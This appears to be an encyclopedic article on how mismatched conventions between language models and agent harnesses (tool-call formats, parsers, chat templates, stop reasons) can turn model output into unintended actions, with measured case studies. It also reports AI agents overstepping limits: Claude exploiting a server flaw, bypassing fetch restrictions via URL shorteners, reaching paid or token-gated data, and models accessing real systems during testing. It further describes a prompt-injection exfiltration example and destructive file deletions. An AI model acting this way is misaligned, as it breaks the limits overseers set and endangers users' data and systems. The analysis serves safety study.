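# Interface contract mismatches between language models and agent harnesses as a source of unsafe actions

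## How a model's text becomes an action

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent combines such a model with a program, called a harness, that acts on the model's output. The harness finds requests in the output, carries them out as commands or function calls, and returns the results to the model so it can continue. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which edit and run software on a user's computer, are two well-known harnesses.

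The model and the harness often come from different developers. They work together only to the extent that they share conventions for how the model writes a request, how it marks the end of a turn and what each message in the conversation means. These conventions form an interface contract. Developers publish some of them and leave others unwritten, and they differ between models. The conventions affect safety because the harness changes real files and accounts based on how it interprets the model's text.

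### The parts of an agent

Every language model of the usual kind works by continuing a sequence of tokens, which are numbered pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words. This is true even of models trained for conversation, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running models, calls it the critical insight for understanding them. A chat model handles a conversation between several speakers as one long sequence to extend.

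Serving software runs the model and offers it to other programs through an API, a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. vLLM is an open-source example; companies with closed models run their own equivalents. A tool is any function that the agent can use, such as one that reads a file or searches the web. "A model cannot actually call the tool itself," according to Hugging Face's *Tool use*. The model writes a request that other code has to act on. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), also distinguishes a proposed call from an executed action. It describes the harness as responsible for checking the call, dispatching it, observing the outcome and, if necessary, rejecting or repairing the call.

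An agent harness acts while a task is still going on. This distinguishes it from two older kinds of harness, the test harness, which runs code under controlled conditions, and the evaluation harness, which puts a model through benchmark tasks and scores it. Starting from this difference, *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a system to be an agent harness. The system must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation. It must give the model a tool interface for perceiving and changing an outside environment. It must manage context by actively selecting what enters and leaves the text that the model reads. It must also have at least one control mechanism that works whether or not the model follows instructions, such as a limit, a verification step or ordinary deterministic code. A program that queries the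 model once and prints the answer fails the first condition. A user interface, a second model and retraining of the model are optional.

The fourth condition is the most open to dispute. A bare loop with a file tool and no limits would still turn text into actions, though Macedo would class it as a demo without guarantee. The discussion below applies to such a loop too, since the conventions about calls and messages are the same with or without the controls.

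*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the agent loop. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before a final message ends the turn.

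### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks when their dentist appointment is, and the answer is in a file called notes.txt. The model is Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes its format in full. The harness provides one tool, read_file.

The harness begins with a list of messages, here only the user's question, and a description of the tool. The description usually takes the form of a JSON schema. JSON is a plain-text notation for structured data, and a schema fixes which fields an object may have and of what type:

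```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "description": "Return the text of a file.",
    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "path": {"type": "string", "description": "Path within the project folder"}
      },
      "required": ["path"]
    }
  }
}
```

The model never sees the code behind the function. The name, the argument and the two descriptions are all it has to go on.

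Next, the chat template combines the messages and the schema into one text. For Qwen3, that text opens with a start-of-turn marker and the word "system". A "Tools" heading follows, then the schema between a pair of tags, then an instruction to write each call as a JSON object between another pair of tags. An end marker closes the system turn. The user's turn comes next, with the question inside the same kind of markers. The text ends with another start marker and the word "assistant", which Hugging Face calls the generation prompt. Because the model only extends text, this prompt makes a reply, rather than more of the user's message, the natural continuation.

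A tokenizer converts the text into numbers. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens. Three are control tokens, which mark the start of a turn, the end of a turn and the end of a document, and the rest stand for pieces of ordinary writing.

The model now extends the sequence one token at a time. Between an opening and a closing tool-call tag it writes:

```json
{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "notes.txt"}}
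```

After the closing tag, the model produces the end-of-turn token, and the serving software stops generating. The emitted call is the text the model has written up to this point, before any software has parsed or changed it.

It is still only text. A tool-call parser, in this case a part of the serving software, searches the output for the tags, reads the JSON between them and fills in the fields of the reply that goes to the harness:

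```json
{
  "id": "call_1",
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": "{\"path\": \"notes.txt\"}"
  }
}
```

The call now has an identifier, and its arguments have changed type. Qwen3 writes them as a JSON object, but OpenAI's API format, which vLLM imitates, uses a string containing JSON. The person who starts the server chooses the parser and, if necessary, the template. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the model generates freely in the ordinary "auto" mode and the parser extracts any calls it finds in the raw text; other modes use constrained decoding, which restricts the model to output that fits the schema.

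The call comes with a stop reason, a label for why generation ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven for the Claude models: a finished answer, a tool call, an output that reached the length limit in the request, a stop phrase chosen by the developer, a full context window (the most text a model can handle at once), a pause in Anthropic's own server-side tools, and a refusal. The basic loop in Anthropic's guide checks only whether the reason is a tool call. If it is, the loop runs the tools and queries the model again. Otherwise, it returns the response.

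The harness then looks up read_file among its functions, decodes the string of arguments and runs the function. For a file reader, this takes a few lines of code, whereas a tool that runs shell commands passes the call to other programs. In this example, read_file returns the line "Dentist: Tuesday, 9:00".

Finally, the harness adds the model's call and the tool's result to the history as two messages, and labels the result with the call's identifier. The template then renders the longer history from the beginning. In Qwen3's format, the line from the file appears inside a user turn, between tags that mark it as a tool response. The model receives the question, its earlier call and the result, writes that the appointment is on Tuesday at nine, and ends its turn. The loop stops because this output contains no call.

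In this kind of loop, the history the harness sends is the model's only record of what has happened. According to Bolin, Codex sends the whole conversation with every request. It keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that the server can reuse earlier computation.

### Contracts in software

Programmers had a theory of such arrangements long before language models. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares one piece of software calling another to a client hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each party's obligation benefits the other, and the courier has no obligation to deliver an oversized parcel.

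In software, the client is the calling code and the supplier is the routine it calls. The client must ensure that the precondition holds when the call begins, and the supplier must ensure that the postcondition holds when the routine finishes. A broken precondition therefore indicates a bug in the client, and a broken postcondition indicates a bug in the supplier. Meyer wants exactly one party to be responsible for each condition. He contrasts this with "defensive programming", the habit of having every routine check everything just in case, which in his view mostly adds code and with it more places for errors.

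An invariant is a condition that holds throughout, whichever routine is running. *Building bug-free O-O software*, an introduction from Eiffel Software, the company behind Meyer's programming language Eiffel, gives the example of a dictionary of limited size, where the number of entries must never fall below zero or exceed the capacity.

For read_file, a precondition might be that the path names an existing file inside the project folder. The postcondition would be that the returned text matches the file and that the file is unchanged. An invariant of the conversation might be that every past call has exactly one result.

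The theory has to be extended somewhat to cover a model and a harness. The two switch roles during the loop. The harness is the client when it sends a prompt and is entitled to well-formed output, and the model is in the client's position when it requests a tool and is entitled to a result. There are also more than two parties, because the template, the parser and the tool often have different authors. The larger difference concerns Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule, under which a client who meets the stated obligations owes nothing further. A programmer can read a routine's preconditions in its text, but training fixed the model's side of the contract, and no one can read it from the weights.

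### What model and harness have to agree on

The shared conventions fall under five clauses.

1. The call format covers how the model marks a call, where the tool's name goes, how the arguments follow, and whether one output may hold several calls or mix calls with ordinary prose.

2. The end of a turn needs a signal that both sides read alike. The model has to produce some token when it is done, the serving software has to stop there and translate the token into a stop reason, and the harness has to map each stop reason to a next step.

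3. Roles and history determine who counts as the speaker of each message and what the model reads of earlier turns. A role need not match a person. Codex, for instance, puts a message with the role "user" ahead of the user's own words to give the working directory and the type of shell. The clause also covers the model's earlier reasoning, which some formats keep and others remove.

4. Arguments have a meaning beyond their type. The schema for read_file requires a string. That the string is a path, and that the path starts from the project folder, the model can learn only from the description or from habit.

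5. Results need a place, a form and a link to the call they answer. Anthropic's API takes them inside a user message, in blocks that carry the identifier of the call, and Anthropic tells developers to put no text of their own straight after them.

Meyer's vocabulary fits these clauses fairly well. The call format and the meaning of arguments are preconditions for running a tool, the form of results is a postcondition, and the rules on history work as invariants because they apply at every turn.

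### Why the clauses differ from model to model

A developer trains a base model on a huge body of text, then trains it further on conversations in a fixed format that the developer chooses. Hugging Face's guide compares two models built on the same base, Mistral-7B. One model's format puts the user's messages between a pair of instruction markers, and the other's labels each speaker with its own marker.

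Tool call formats vary at least as much. vLLM's documentation lists more than twenty parsers, including separate ones for versions of the same model family, such as DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 or GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7. According to a parser list from NVIDIA, Microsoft's Phi-4 writes JSON after the word "functools", and Llama 4 writes calls as a Python list. In Llama 4's format, the example above would be `[read_file(path='notes.txt')]`.

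Formats can differ widely even between two open-weight models from the same year. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on its own format, Harmony, and warns in the format's documentation that the models will not work correctly without it (OpenAI, 2025).

| Clause | Qwen3 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Call format | JSON object with name and arguments, between tags | Tool name in the message header, arguments alone in the body |
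| End of turn | The same token after a call and after an answer | One stop token for a call, another for a finished answer |
| Roles and history | System, user and assistant; old reasoning removed except during multi-step tool calls | System, developer, user, assistant and tool, in descending authority; reasoning removed after a final answer, kept across tool calls |
| Arguments | Described by a JSON schema in the system message | Described in a TypeScript-like notation, normally in the developer message |
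| Results | Tagged text inside a user turn | A separate message in the tool role |

The last row matters because the same line from notes.txt reaches Qwen3 as part of a user turn, but reaches gpt-oss in the role with the lowest priority when instructions conflict.

Training can also teach a model to call particular tools. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, gave gpt-oss-20b 651 snippets of reasoning from agent logs with no tools defined, and recorded which tools it tried to call anyway. The most frequent were a command runner called container.exec (4.8 percent), a directory lister called print_tree (3.4 percent) and a file editor called apply_patch (1.2 percent). These rates are low, but the model used consistent arguments. When asked to call print_tree by name, it supplied a path in all 108 calls and a depth in 99 percent of them. When asked to list its tools, the model named more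 than 170, most of which it never called in any of the experiments, so its list is a poor guide to what it learned. The file reader that Mavrin recovered is called open_file and takes a path with optional line numbers, so a harness that offers read_file gives this model a tool similar but not identical to the one it was trained on.

Some developers train a model together with one harness. Willison (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua, who works with developers at OpenAI, as saying that the Codex models are trained in the presence of the Codex harness, and adds that he had not seen anyone inside the company acknowledge this before. Consistent with this, OpenAI recommends that developers who want to align their own harness with Codex CLI start from Codex CLI's standard prompt and adopt its implementation of apply_patch. Codex CLI also ships with separate instructions for individual models. Cursor, whose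 code editor runs models from several laboratories, adapts its harness to each model. It observes that models may favour patterns close to those they saw in training, so for each new model it combines instructions and tools familiar to the model with its own and tunes the mixture on an internal benchmark.

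## What a contract mismatch is, and when it makes an action unsafe

Suppose the dentist moves the appointment to Wednesday, and the user asks the agent to correct notes.txt. The harness's editing tool takes an old piece of text and a new one. During training, the model used an editor that changes only the first match. The dentist appointment comes first in the file, so the model calls the tool to replace "Tuesday" with "Wednesday". But this tool changes every match, so it corrects the appointment and also changes a piano lesson and a rubbish collection to Wednesday.

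A contract mismatch occurs when two components follow conventions that disagree. Python's string replacement changes every match by default, while JavaScript's changes only the first match when the search pattern is plain text. Both rules are reasonable. Here, the model wrote its request under one rule and the tool carried it out under the other, so the mismatch arose without either side malfunctioning.

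Suppose a sender writes a message *m*. Let *S(m)* be what the message expresses under the sender's convention, and *R(m)* what the receiver does with it under the receiver's convention. A mismatch occurs when *m* is well formed by the sender's convention and the receiver applies its own convention correctly, but *R(m)* differs from *S(m)*. The model sends tool calls, and the harness sends prompts and tool results. When the harness is the sender, *R(m)* is how the model interprets the message.

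In practice, *S* is harder to determine than *R*. A programmer can find *R* by reading the tool's code, but the evidence for *S*, the model's convention, is indirect. It comes from a published format, the tool description in the prompt, or very regular behaviour, such as gpt-oss-20b's consistent arguments for print_tree. Without such evidence, a diagnosis of mismatch is a guess about what the model meant.

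### The gap between intent and execution

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026; see also the essay *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*) describes a broader problem called the intent-execution gap. The gap can arise when the harness carries out the model's action or when it returns the result. The harness may patch every match of a function call when the model intended to replace only one, or it may shorten a long output and cut out the failed test that the model needed to see.

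The essay describes three ways a simple text-replacing editor can go wrong. The text to be replaced may occur in several places, so the harness can't determine which one the model meant. The model may supply only a fragment of a line, which may also appear in a comment or an unrelated expression. The tool may report only that the edit succeeded, without showing the model what changed. The AWS team's own harness, Simple Strands Agent, rejects duplicate and partial-line matches with a message that helps the model write a more precise request. After a successful edit, it returns a diff that lists the lines added and removed.

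The diff exposes any unintended change, but only after the change has been made. The model then has to decide whether to roll back, repair the damage or carry on with files that may be corrupt. The essay's principle is that a harness should not execute an underspecified request by guessing. Refusing ambiguous edits is at least compatible with good performance, since Gupta and colleagues matched or exceeded the published score for 61 of 66 pairs of model and benchmark. That comparison can't show how much the editing rules contributed.

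The intent-execution gap covers more than contract mismatches do, because it depends on what the model intends. If the model in the notes.txt example had no settled convention about repeated matches and simply overlooked the other Tuesdays, there would still be a gap between intent and execution, but the cause would be a careless request rather than a contract mismatch. The narrower notion is more practical because investigators can sometimes check what a call expresses under a known convention, but can rarely check what the model intended.

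### Neighbouring causes

To distinguish a mismatch from most other causes of a bad action, we can ask whether the same call would still have led to that action if the harness had interpreted it exactly according to the model's own convention. If so, something else caused the action.

An unsafe action can come from a plain mistake by the model. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a log after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` means the user's entire home directory. Any shell that ran this command correctly would delete that directory. The same is true of the case in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, where the model mistook the home directory for a temporary backup.

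The test alone won't exclude an ordinary harness bug, which also fails to carry out what the model expressed. But a buggy harness breaks its own rule. If the editing tool is documented to change only the first match and its code changes all of them, Meyer's scheme puts the fault with the supplier. In a mismatch, nobody is at fault until someone decides which convention governs. In practice, bugs and mismatches can be hard to tell apart because so many conventions are unwritten. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of issue reports in which some failures occurred only when particular model behaviours combined with a harness's parsing, control flow or handling of context.

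Malicious instructions can reach a model through a web page or a document. Willison (2026) gives the example of an attacker who tells a model to add the user's recent answers to a web address and then visit it, a request that Anthropic's fetch tool blocks. A harness without such a block would do exactly what the model's call expressed, so the attack does not require a mismatch. A mismatch can still help an attacker, for instance if the harness presents the page's text in a form that the model reads as the user's words.

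Finally, a model may pursue the wrong aim. In what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, the model acts on its own motivation, such as protecting another model or shaping an evaluation, against the user's instructions. Perfect parsing does not help here, because the harness would carry out the misaligned call more reliably than it would with a bad parser.

### Error, omission or a different action

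When *R(m)* differs from *S(m)*, the receiver may report an error, do nothing, or do something else. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical programs, describes both failed calls and a call that did something else. Some harnesses parsed output so rigidly that they turned recoverable descriptions of an action into unparseable or unregistered calls. In a program called autoMate, by contrast, the call passed schema validation, but the code behind the scroll tool replaced the requested 200 pixels with a system value of 500, so the page scrolled past its target. Whether this is a mismatch or a bug depends on what autoMate specified about the argument. Either way, the adapter made the replacement without telling the model.

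An error is usually the least harmful outcome, since the model can read the message and try again. Some harnesses try to repair the call instead. *EvoX* (2026) describes one that separates the action a model selected from how the model wrote it, so it can carry out some calls that the interface could not process directly. This is useful when the harness recovers the right action, but a wrong repair replaces a reported error with a silent mismatch. The AWS essay warns against this kind of guessing.

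In an omission, the model writes a call that never reaches the harness. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, studied outputs that contained call-shaped text while the serving software reported no calls. A basic loop would treat such an output as a final answer and stop. This is often harmless, but some actions are safe only because of an earlier one. Suppose a model asks for a backup and then a deletion in a single output, and the parser finds only the deletion. The harness executes the deletion exactly as written, but it is now dangerous because the backup was omitted.

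### What makes a changed action unsafe

The third outcome, in which a different action is executed silently, leads to harm most directly. Three further conditions must still hold for harm to occur, and the changed entries in notes.txt illustrate each one.

A mismatch makes an action unsafe only if the changed action is valid. The file contained several instances of "Tuesday", so the tool found something to replace each time and returned no error. If the mismatch had produced a string that matched nothing, the edit would have failed and left the file intact.

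The action must also be permitted. The harness allows edits inside the project folder, and this edit was inside it. Permission rules like this compare an action with a list of allowed actions, not with what the model expressed. Asking the user for approval helps if the harness shows the action in its final form, but a user who approves a command before the shell interprets it has approved only the uninterpreted version.

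The action must also be hard to undo. Changing every "Wednesday" back wouldn't repair notes.txt, because it would also move the entries that belonged on Wednesday originally, and the file no longer shows which ones those were. A saved copy would make the file recoverable, so the same mismatch can be safe on a computer with a backup and unsafe on one without. Backups don't help with a payment or a sent email. The autoMate scroll was valid and evidently permitted, but the agent could undo it by scrolling back, unless its next click had already landed on the wrong button.

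### The argument, premise by premise

The case for treating mismatches as a safety problem, and not only as a source of failed tasks, has four premises:

1. A harness executes the parsed action, not the model's text.
2. Parsing depends on conventions that vary from model to model.
3. Some misreadings produce a valid but different action.
4. Some of these different actions do harm.

Harnesses execute the parsed action almost by definition, given the distinction between a proposed call and an executed action. Zhang and colleagues write the proposal at step *t* as *y<sub>t</sub>* and the action as *a<sub>t</sub>*, and allow one output to lead to no action, one action or several. This scheme does not guarantee that *a<sub>t</sub>* is what *y<sub>t</sub>* expressed, which depends on how well the mapping from output to action fits the model.

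Experiments by Wang and Sang support the view that tool calling depends on model-specific conventions. Replacing only a mismatched chat template or only a mismatched parser did not restore parsing, but replacing both recovered calls from 196 of 200 first requests. In a separate training run with a 7-billion-parameter model, they changed only the parser, and the number of executed tool calls rose from 10 to 16,844. This was a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

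The company that runs a closed model also supplies its parser, so an outside harness never handles the raw call format. Mismatches can still arise over what an argument means, how a result should look, or how to handle a stop reason.

The objection that most mismatches merely crash, rather than produce valid but different actions, is partly right. Call formats contain a good deal of redundancy, since tags, brackets and field names all have to be in place. A parser that expects JSON between two tags but receives a Python list will find nothing or broken JSON, and hardly ever a valid call to another tool. Wang and Sang's experiments partly fit this pattern. The mismatched parser produced missing calls rather than wrong ones, but instead of crashing, the interface reported that there were no calls.

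The objection is much weaker for argument values, because where nearly every value is valid, a misread one tends to be valid too. Almost any string can serve as replacement text, and almost any number can serve as a scroll distance. A shell command with an altered quotation mark is often still a valid shell command.

*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) measured this by replaying recorded calls through the execution path, the steps between the parser and the target program. Of the 11,982 calls exposed to a possible change, 1,199 (10.0 percent) were changed. In tests of ten harnesses, every payload that a harness changed was reported as a success. However, where a harness on Linux passed the command to its shell as an argument, all 161,214 calls in a held-out set from Codex arrived as written.

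The premise is true of some execution paths and, as far as anyone has measured, false of others. These figures don't show whether most mismatches crash, because the 10.0 percent is a share of exposed calls, not of all mismatches, but the argument holds as long as some don't. Developers also tend to find and fix a mismatch that produces errors, while one that reports success can stay in place for a long time.

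The evidence is thinnest for harm. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, describes a deletion of 717 GB and attributes it to a Windows path that a Unix-style shell misread. This kind of misreading can happen because Windows separates folders with backslashes, while a Unix-style shell treats a backslash as an instruction about the next character and drops it. An unquoted `C:\Users\George\old-project` therefore becomes `C:UsersGeorgeold-project`. But that name most likely matches nothing, so deleting it would do no damage. Something more must have happened for the command to reach 717 GB of files.

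It's also unclear whether this was a contract mismatch. If the harness specified a Unix-style shell, the unquoted path was the model's mistake. If the harness offered only a tool for running commands on a Windows machine, and the model reasonably wrote for a Windows shell, this would be a mismatch with serious consequences.

The premise that contract mismatches cause unsafe actions therefore rests mostly on inference. Harnesses silently change a measurable share of exposed shell commands, shell commands can delete files, and the mechanism does not exclude those that do. This inference does not provide an estimate of how often harm occurs.

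### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on Windows in 103 seconds. The post has since been removed, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest retelling in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

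The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and deleted the contents of the folders they led to, but left the junctions themselves in place.

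The script logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer identified the rest as live files. The deletion also reached the .git folder, which holds the project's local history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer it had broken something.

Judging by the published accounts, this did not break any convention between model and harness. The model wrote a script and the harness ran it as written. A harness that interpreted the call perfectly would have deleted the same files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same explanation, that the agent treated the junctions as actual folders. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, also traces the loss to an error in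 the generated script.

The script's error doesn't count as a contract mismatch, because Windows documents how junctions behave and a program that deletes folders has to allow for them. In Meyer's terms, the client failed to meet its obligations, and here the client was code that the model had written. The script's rule (enter every folder and delete its contents) did conflict with the Windows rule (present a junction as a folder), but if that were enough, nearly every programming error would be a contract mismatch.

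*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), an essay on software engineering with agents, has a better term for this case. It uses "model gap" for a description of the environment (the "model" here, not a language model) that omits something that matters in the real environment. The script suited a disk without junctions, but the real disk had them.

New facts could change the classification. If the harness had rewritten the command before passing it to the shell, or if a deletion tool documented as not following links had followed them, the fault would lie in the contract or the tool. None of the accounts above describes anything like this.

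The case met all three conditions for harm without a mismatch. The deletions were valid, nothing forbade them, and no complete copy existed. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach, does not work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows.

### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used URL shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the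 behaviour significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

Most of these cases contrast with contract mismatches. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," and the model left the name and contact fields empty. The model wrote that sentence itself, and a harness that interpreted Claude's conventions perfectly would have submitted the same form. Whether to call such an action a mistake or the pursuit of a wrong aim depends on the model, not the interface contract.

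The use of URL shorteners is a little closer to a contract mismatch, but it still isn't one. A shortener provides a short address that redirects to another. The fetch tool accepted the short address and followed it, which is what Claude's call meant. The restriction evidently didn't achieve what its designers wanted, but that was because it had a gap, not because Claude and the tool interpreted the call differently.

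An earlier incident somewhat resembles a contract mismatch, but between two organisations rather than between a model and a harness. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left an evaluation environment connected to the internet, and that models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The misunderstanding was about the network, not the meaning of anything the models wrote.

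A workaround could result from a real mismatch if the harness's developer and the model follow different conventions for interpreting results. Suppose a tool refuses a request and returns only the words "request failed". The developer intends the message as an instruction to stop, but the model, whose training included many failed requests, treats it as a technical fault and tries another route. Establishing that this happened in any of Anthropic's cases would require the exact text that the tool returned before Claude tried something else.

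## Tool-call formats: when the parser and the model disagree

Call-format mismatches are easier to establish than most others because the emitted call and the parsed call are both text and can be logged. There is good evidence of calls being lost between the model and the harness, but much less evidence of calls being altered on the way.

### One call in seven formats

This is how seven model families write the call to read_file, with tags and marker tokens put into words:

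| Model family | The call |
|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen3 | Call tag, `{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "notes.txt"}}`, closing tag |
| Qwen3-Coder | Call tag, function tag containing the name read_file, parameter tag containing the name path, `notes.txt`, closing tags |
| GLM-4.5 | Call tag, `read_file`, then `path` between key tags and `notes.txt` between value tags, closing tag |
| Kimi K2 | Section marker, call marker, `functions.read_file:0`, argument marker, `{"path": "notes.txt"}`, two end markers |
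| Llama 3 | `{"name": "read_file", "parameters": {"path": "notes.txt"}}`, sometimes after a marker |
| Llama 4 | `[read_file(path='notes.txt')]` |
| Mistral | Call marker, `[{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "notes.txt"}}]` |

Hermes is a series of open models from Nous Research, and several other developers use its tool-call format. NVIDIA's list has a separate parser for each of the seven rows.

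If an operator picks the wrong parser, the result depends on how much its format overlaps with the model's. A Hermes parser finds no call tag in Kimi's output, so it returns the whole text as an ordinary answer. It finds the right tag in Qwen3-Coder's output but can't parse the contents because they are not JSON.

A more lenient parser might accept any JSON object that contains a tool's name, and it would find the call in Llama 3's output. But if it looks for the values under "arguments", it finds nothing, because Llama 3 labels them "parameters". According to the software company Red Hat, the parser may then pass on an empty or wrong set of values without raising an error, so the tool runs with the wrong input.

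Unlike JSON, the XML-like formats of Qwen3-Coder and GLM don't put text values in quotation marks, so the output alone does not show whether `10` is a number or text. The parser has to look up the type in the tool's schema.

### Calls that never arrived

Wang and Sang studied Qwen2.5-Coder paired with vLLM's Hermes parser. A careful operator could easily have chosen this pairing, because vLLM's documentation recommends the parser for the Qwen2.5 family, which includes Qwen2.5-Coder. But the model tends to write its calls as a plain block of JSON without the Hermes tags. A user had already reported this to vLLM's developers in January 2026, and they closed the request without acting on it.

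The main experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Coder model and 200 cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use. Wang and Sang combined two templates with two parsers and counted the first requests that yielded a parsed call:

| | Documented template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Dedicated parser | 0 of 200 | 196 of 200 |

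The dedicated template and parser come from a community project. The template shows the model example calls between a different pair of tags, and the parser looks for those tags, so neither works alone. Without the new template, nothing in the prompt leads the model to write the new tags. If the template is used with the Hermes parser, the model presumably writes them, but that parser looks for different tags.

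Most of the missing calls were present in the model's output. With the documented pair, 166 of the 200 responses contained a JSON call to a tool that the request offered, and the server reported no errors. On the 100 single-turn cases, the benchmark's official score was 0.00 with the documented pair and 0.96 with the dedicated one. Wang and Sang then ran a simple JSON extractor over the 100 stored responses that had scored zero, and 92 passed the official check.

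vLLM's Hermes parser hadn't malfunctioned either. In a replay of 4,254 first turns, Wang and Sang found no case in which the parser had missed a call that its rules accept. The failure is therefore a contract mismatch in the strict sense, and one of the best documented.

The server missed more calls from larger models. It reported no calls from any of five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while outputs containing a recognisable call rose with size from 0 to 4, 21, 36 and 80 in 100. These counts come from an automatic classifier, and human judges confirmed 36 of the 40 positives they checked, so the true figures may differ somewhat. Anyone who looked only at the parsed calls would have concluded that larger Coder models are no better at using tools than small ones.

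In a second benchmark, τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer service worker who can look up and change records. On its 115 retail tasks, the documented pair executed no calls and the dedicated pair executed 636. The number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance. τ-bench scores the final state of the environment, so the seven tasks solved without tool calls presumably required no changes.

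Telling the model more firmly to call its tools did not help when Wang and Sang tried it on the 1.5-billion-parameter Coder model. The parser still accepted none of 100 outputs, and the number of programming problems the model solved fell from 31 to 15. The dedicated pair also does not work for every model in the family. On the same kind of problem, it recovered calls from 84 of 100 outputs at 7 billion parameters, but from only one at 3 billion.

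### Calls to the wrong tool

Wang and Sang asked Llama-3.1-8B to write a Python function and gave it one tool, run_tests, to check its code. In 23 of 100 problems, the model instead called the function it was supposed to write, such as check_password_strength, as if it were a tool. The parser passed these calls on exactly as the model had written them. The model still made 22 wrong calls with a fuller description of the tool, and 22 with the official chat template. The number rose to 59 when the prompt included an instruction to reason before calling.

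A strict schema brought it from 22 to 0. This setting used constrained decoding, so the model could write only a call to run_tests with a single code argument. Calls that ran successfully rose from 73 to 97, and solved problems from 44 to 61.

A new parser changes how software reads text the model has already written, whereas a strict schema restricts what the model can write. Strict schemas would not have recovered the Coder model's lost calls from the stored text, and no parser could have turned a call to check_password_strength into a sensible call to run_tests. A strict schema also can't ensure that the code inside the call is any good.

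### A training run with a closed channel

The same mismatch can affect training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. In the training experiment mentioned earlier, Wang and Sang trained the 7-billion-parameter Coder model for 150 steps with each parser. The matching parser raised the number of executed calls from 10 to 16,844. With the Hermes parser, the model wrote 8,689 outputs that looked like calls.

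Restoring the calls brought no measured gain. On 542 programming problems not used in training, the model trained with a working tool solved 427 and the model trained without one solved 430. In a second evaluation, where the models had to call the tool on their own initiative, each solved 248.

The experiment had only one run per parser and updated only a small set of added parameters, and its first evaluation returned test results in a different form from training. It doesn't show that working tools are useless in training. But anyone who watched only the scores on held-out problems would have had no reason to suspect the parser, even though it blocked nearly every call throughout the run.

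### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Qwen2.5-Coder had the wrong parser, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost most of its tool calls in vLLM even with its own parser. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a contributor found the cause using about 4,000 requests from the K2 Vendor Verifier, a test for companies that host the model. Moonshot's own API had returned 1,286 successful calls on this test and a faster version of the API had returned 1,301, while vLLM returned 218.

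Most of the loss came from a single option, which makes Kimi's code end the prompt with the generation prompt, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The code accepted this option through a catch-all for extra settings instead of declaring it by name. For security, vLLM deliberately passes on only the options that a function declares by name, so it dropped this one without an error. The prompt then ended after the user's message, without the marker Kimi requires, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying to it.

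The contributor found this by building the prompt separately and sending it to a lower-level part of vLLM that applies no template. Most of the failures went away, so the fault had to be in how vLLM used the template.

The second cause affected only conversations that already contained tool calls. When an assistant message contains only a tool call, its text field is an empty string. vLLM converts this string into its standard internal form, a list with one empty piece of text. Kimi's template could handle only strings, so it printed the list into the prompt, putting `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` at the start of the model's earlier turn.

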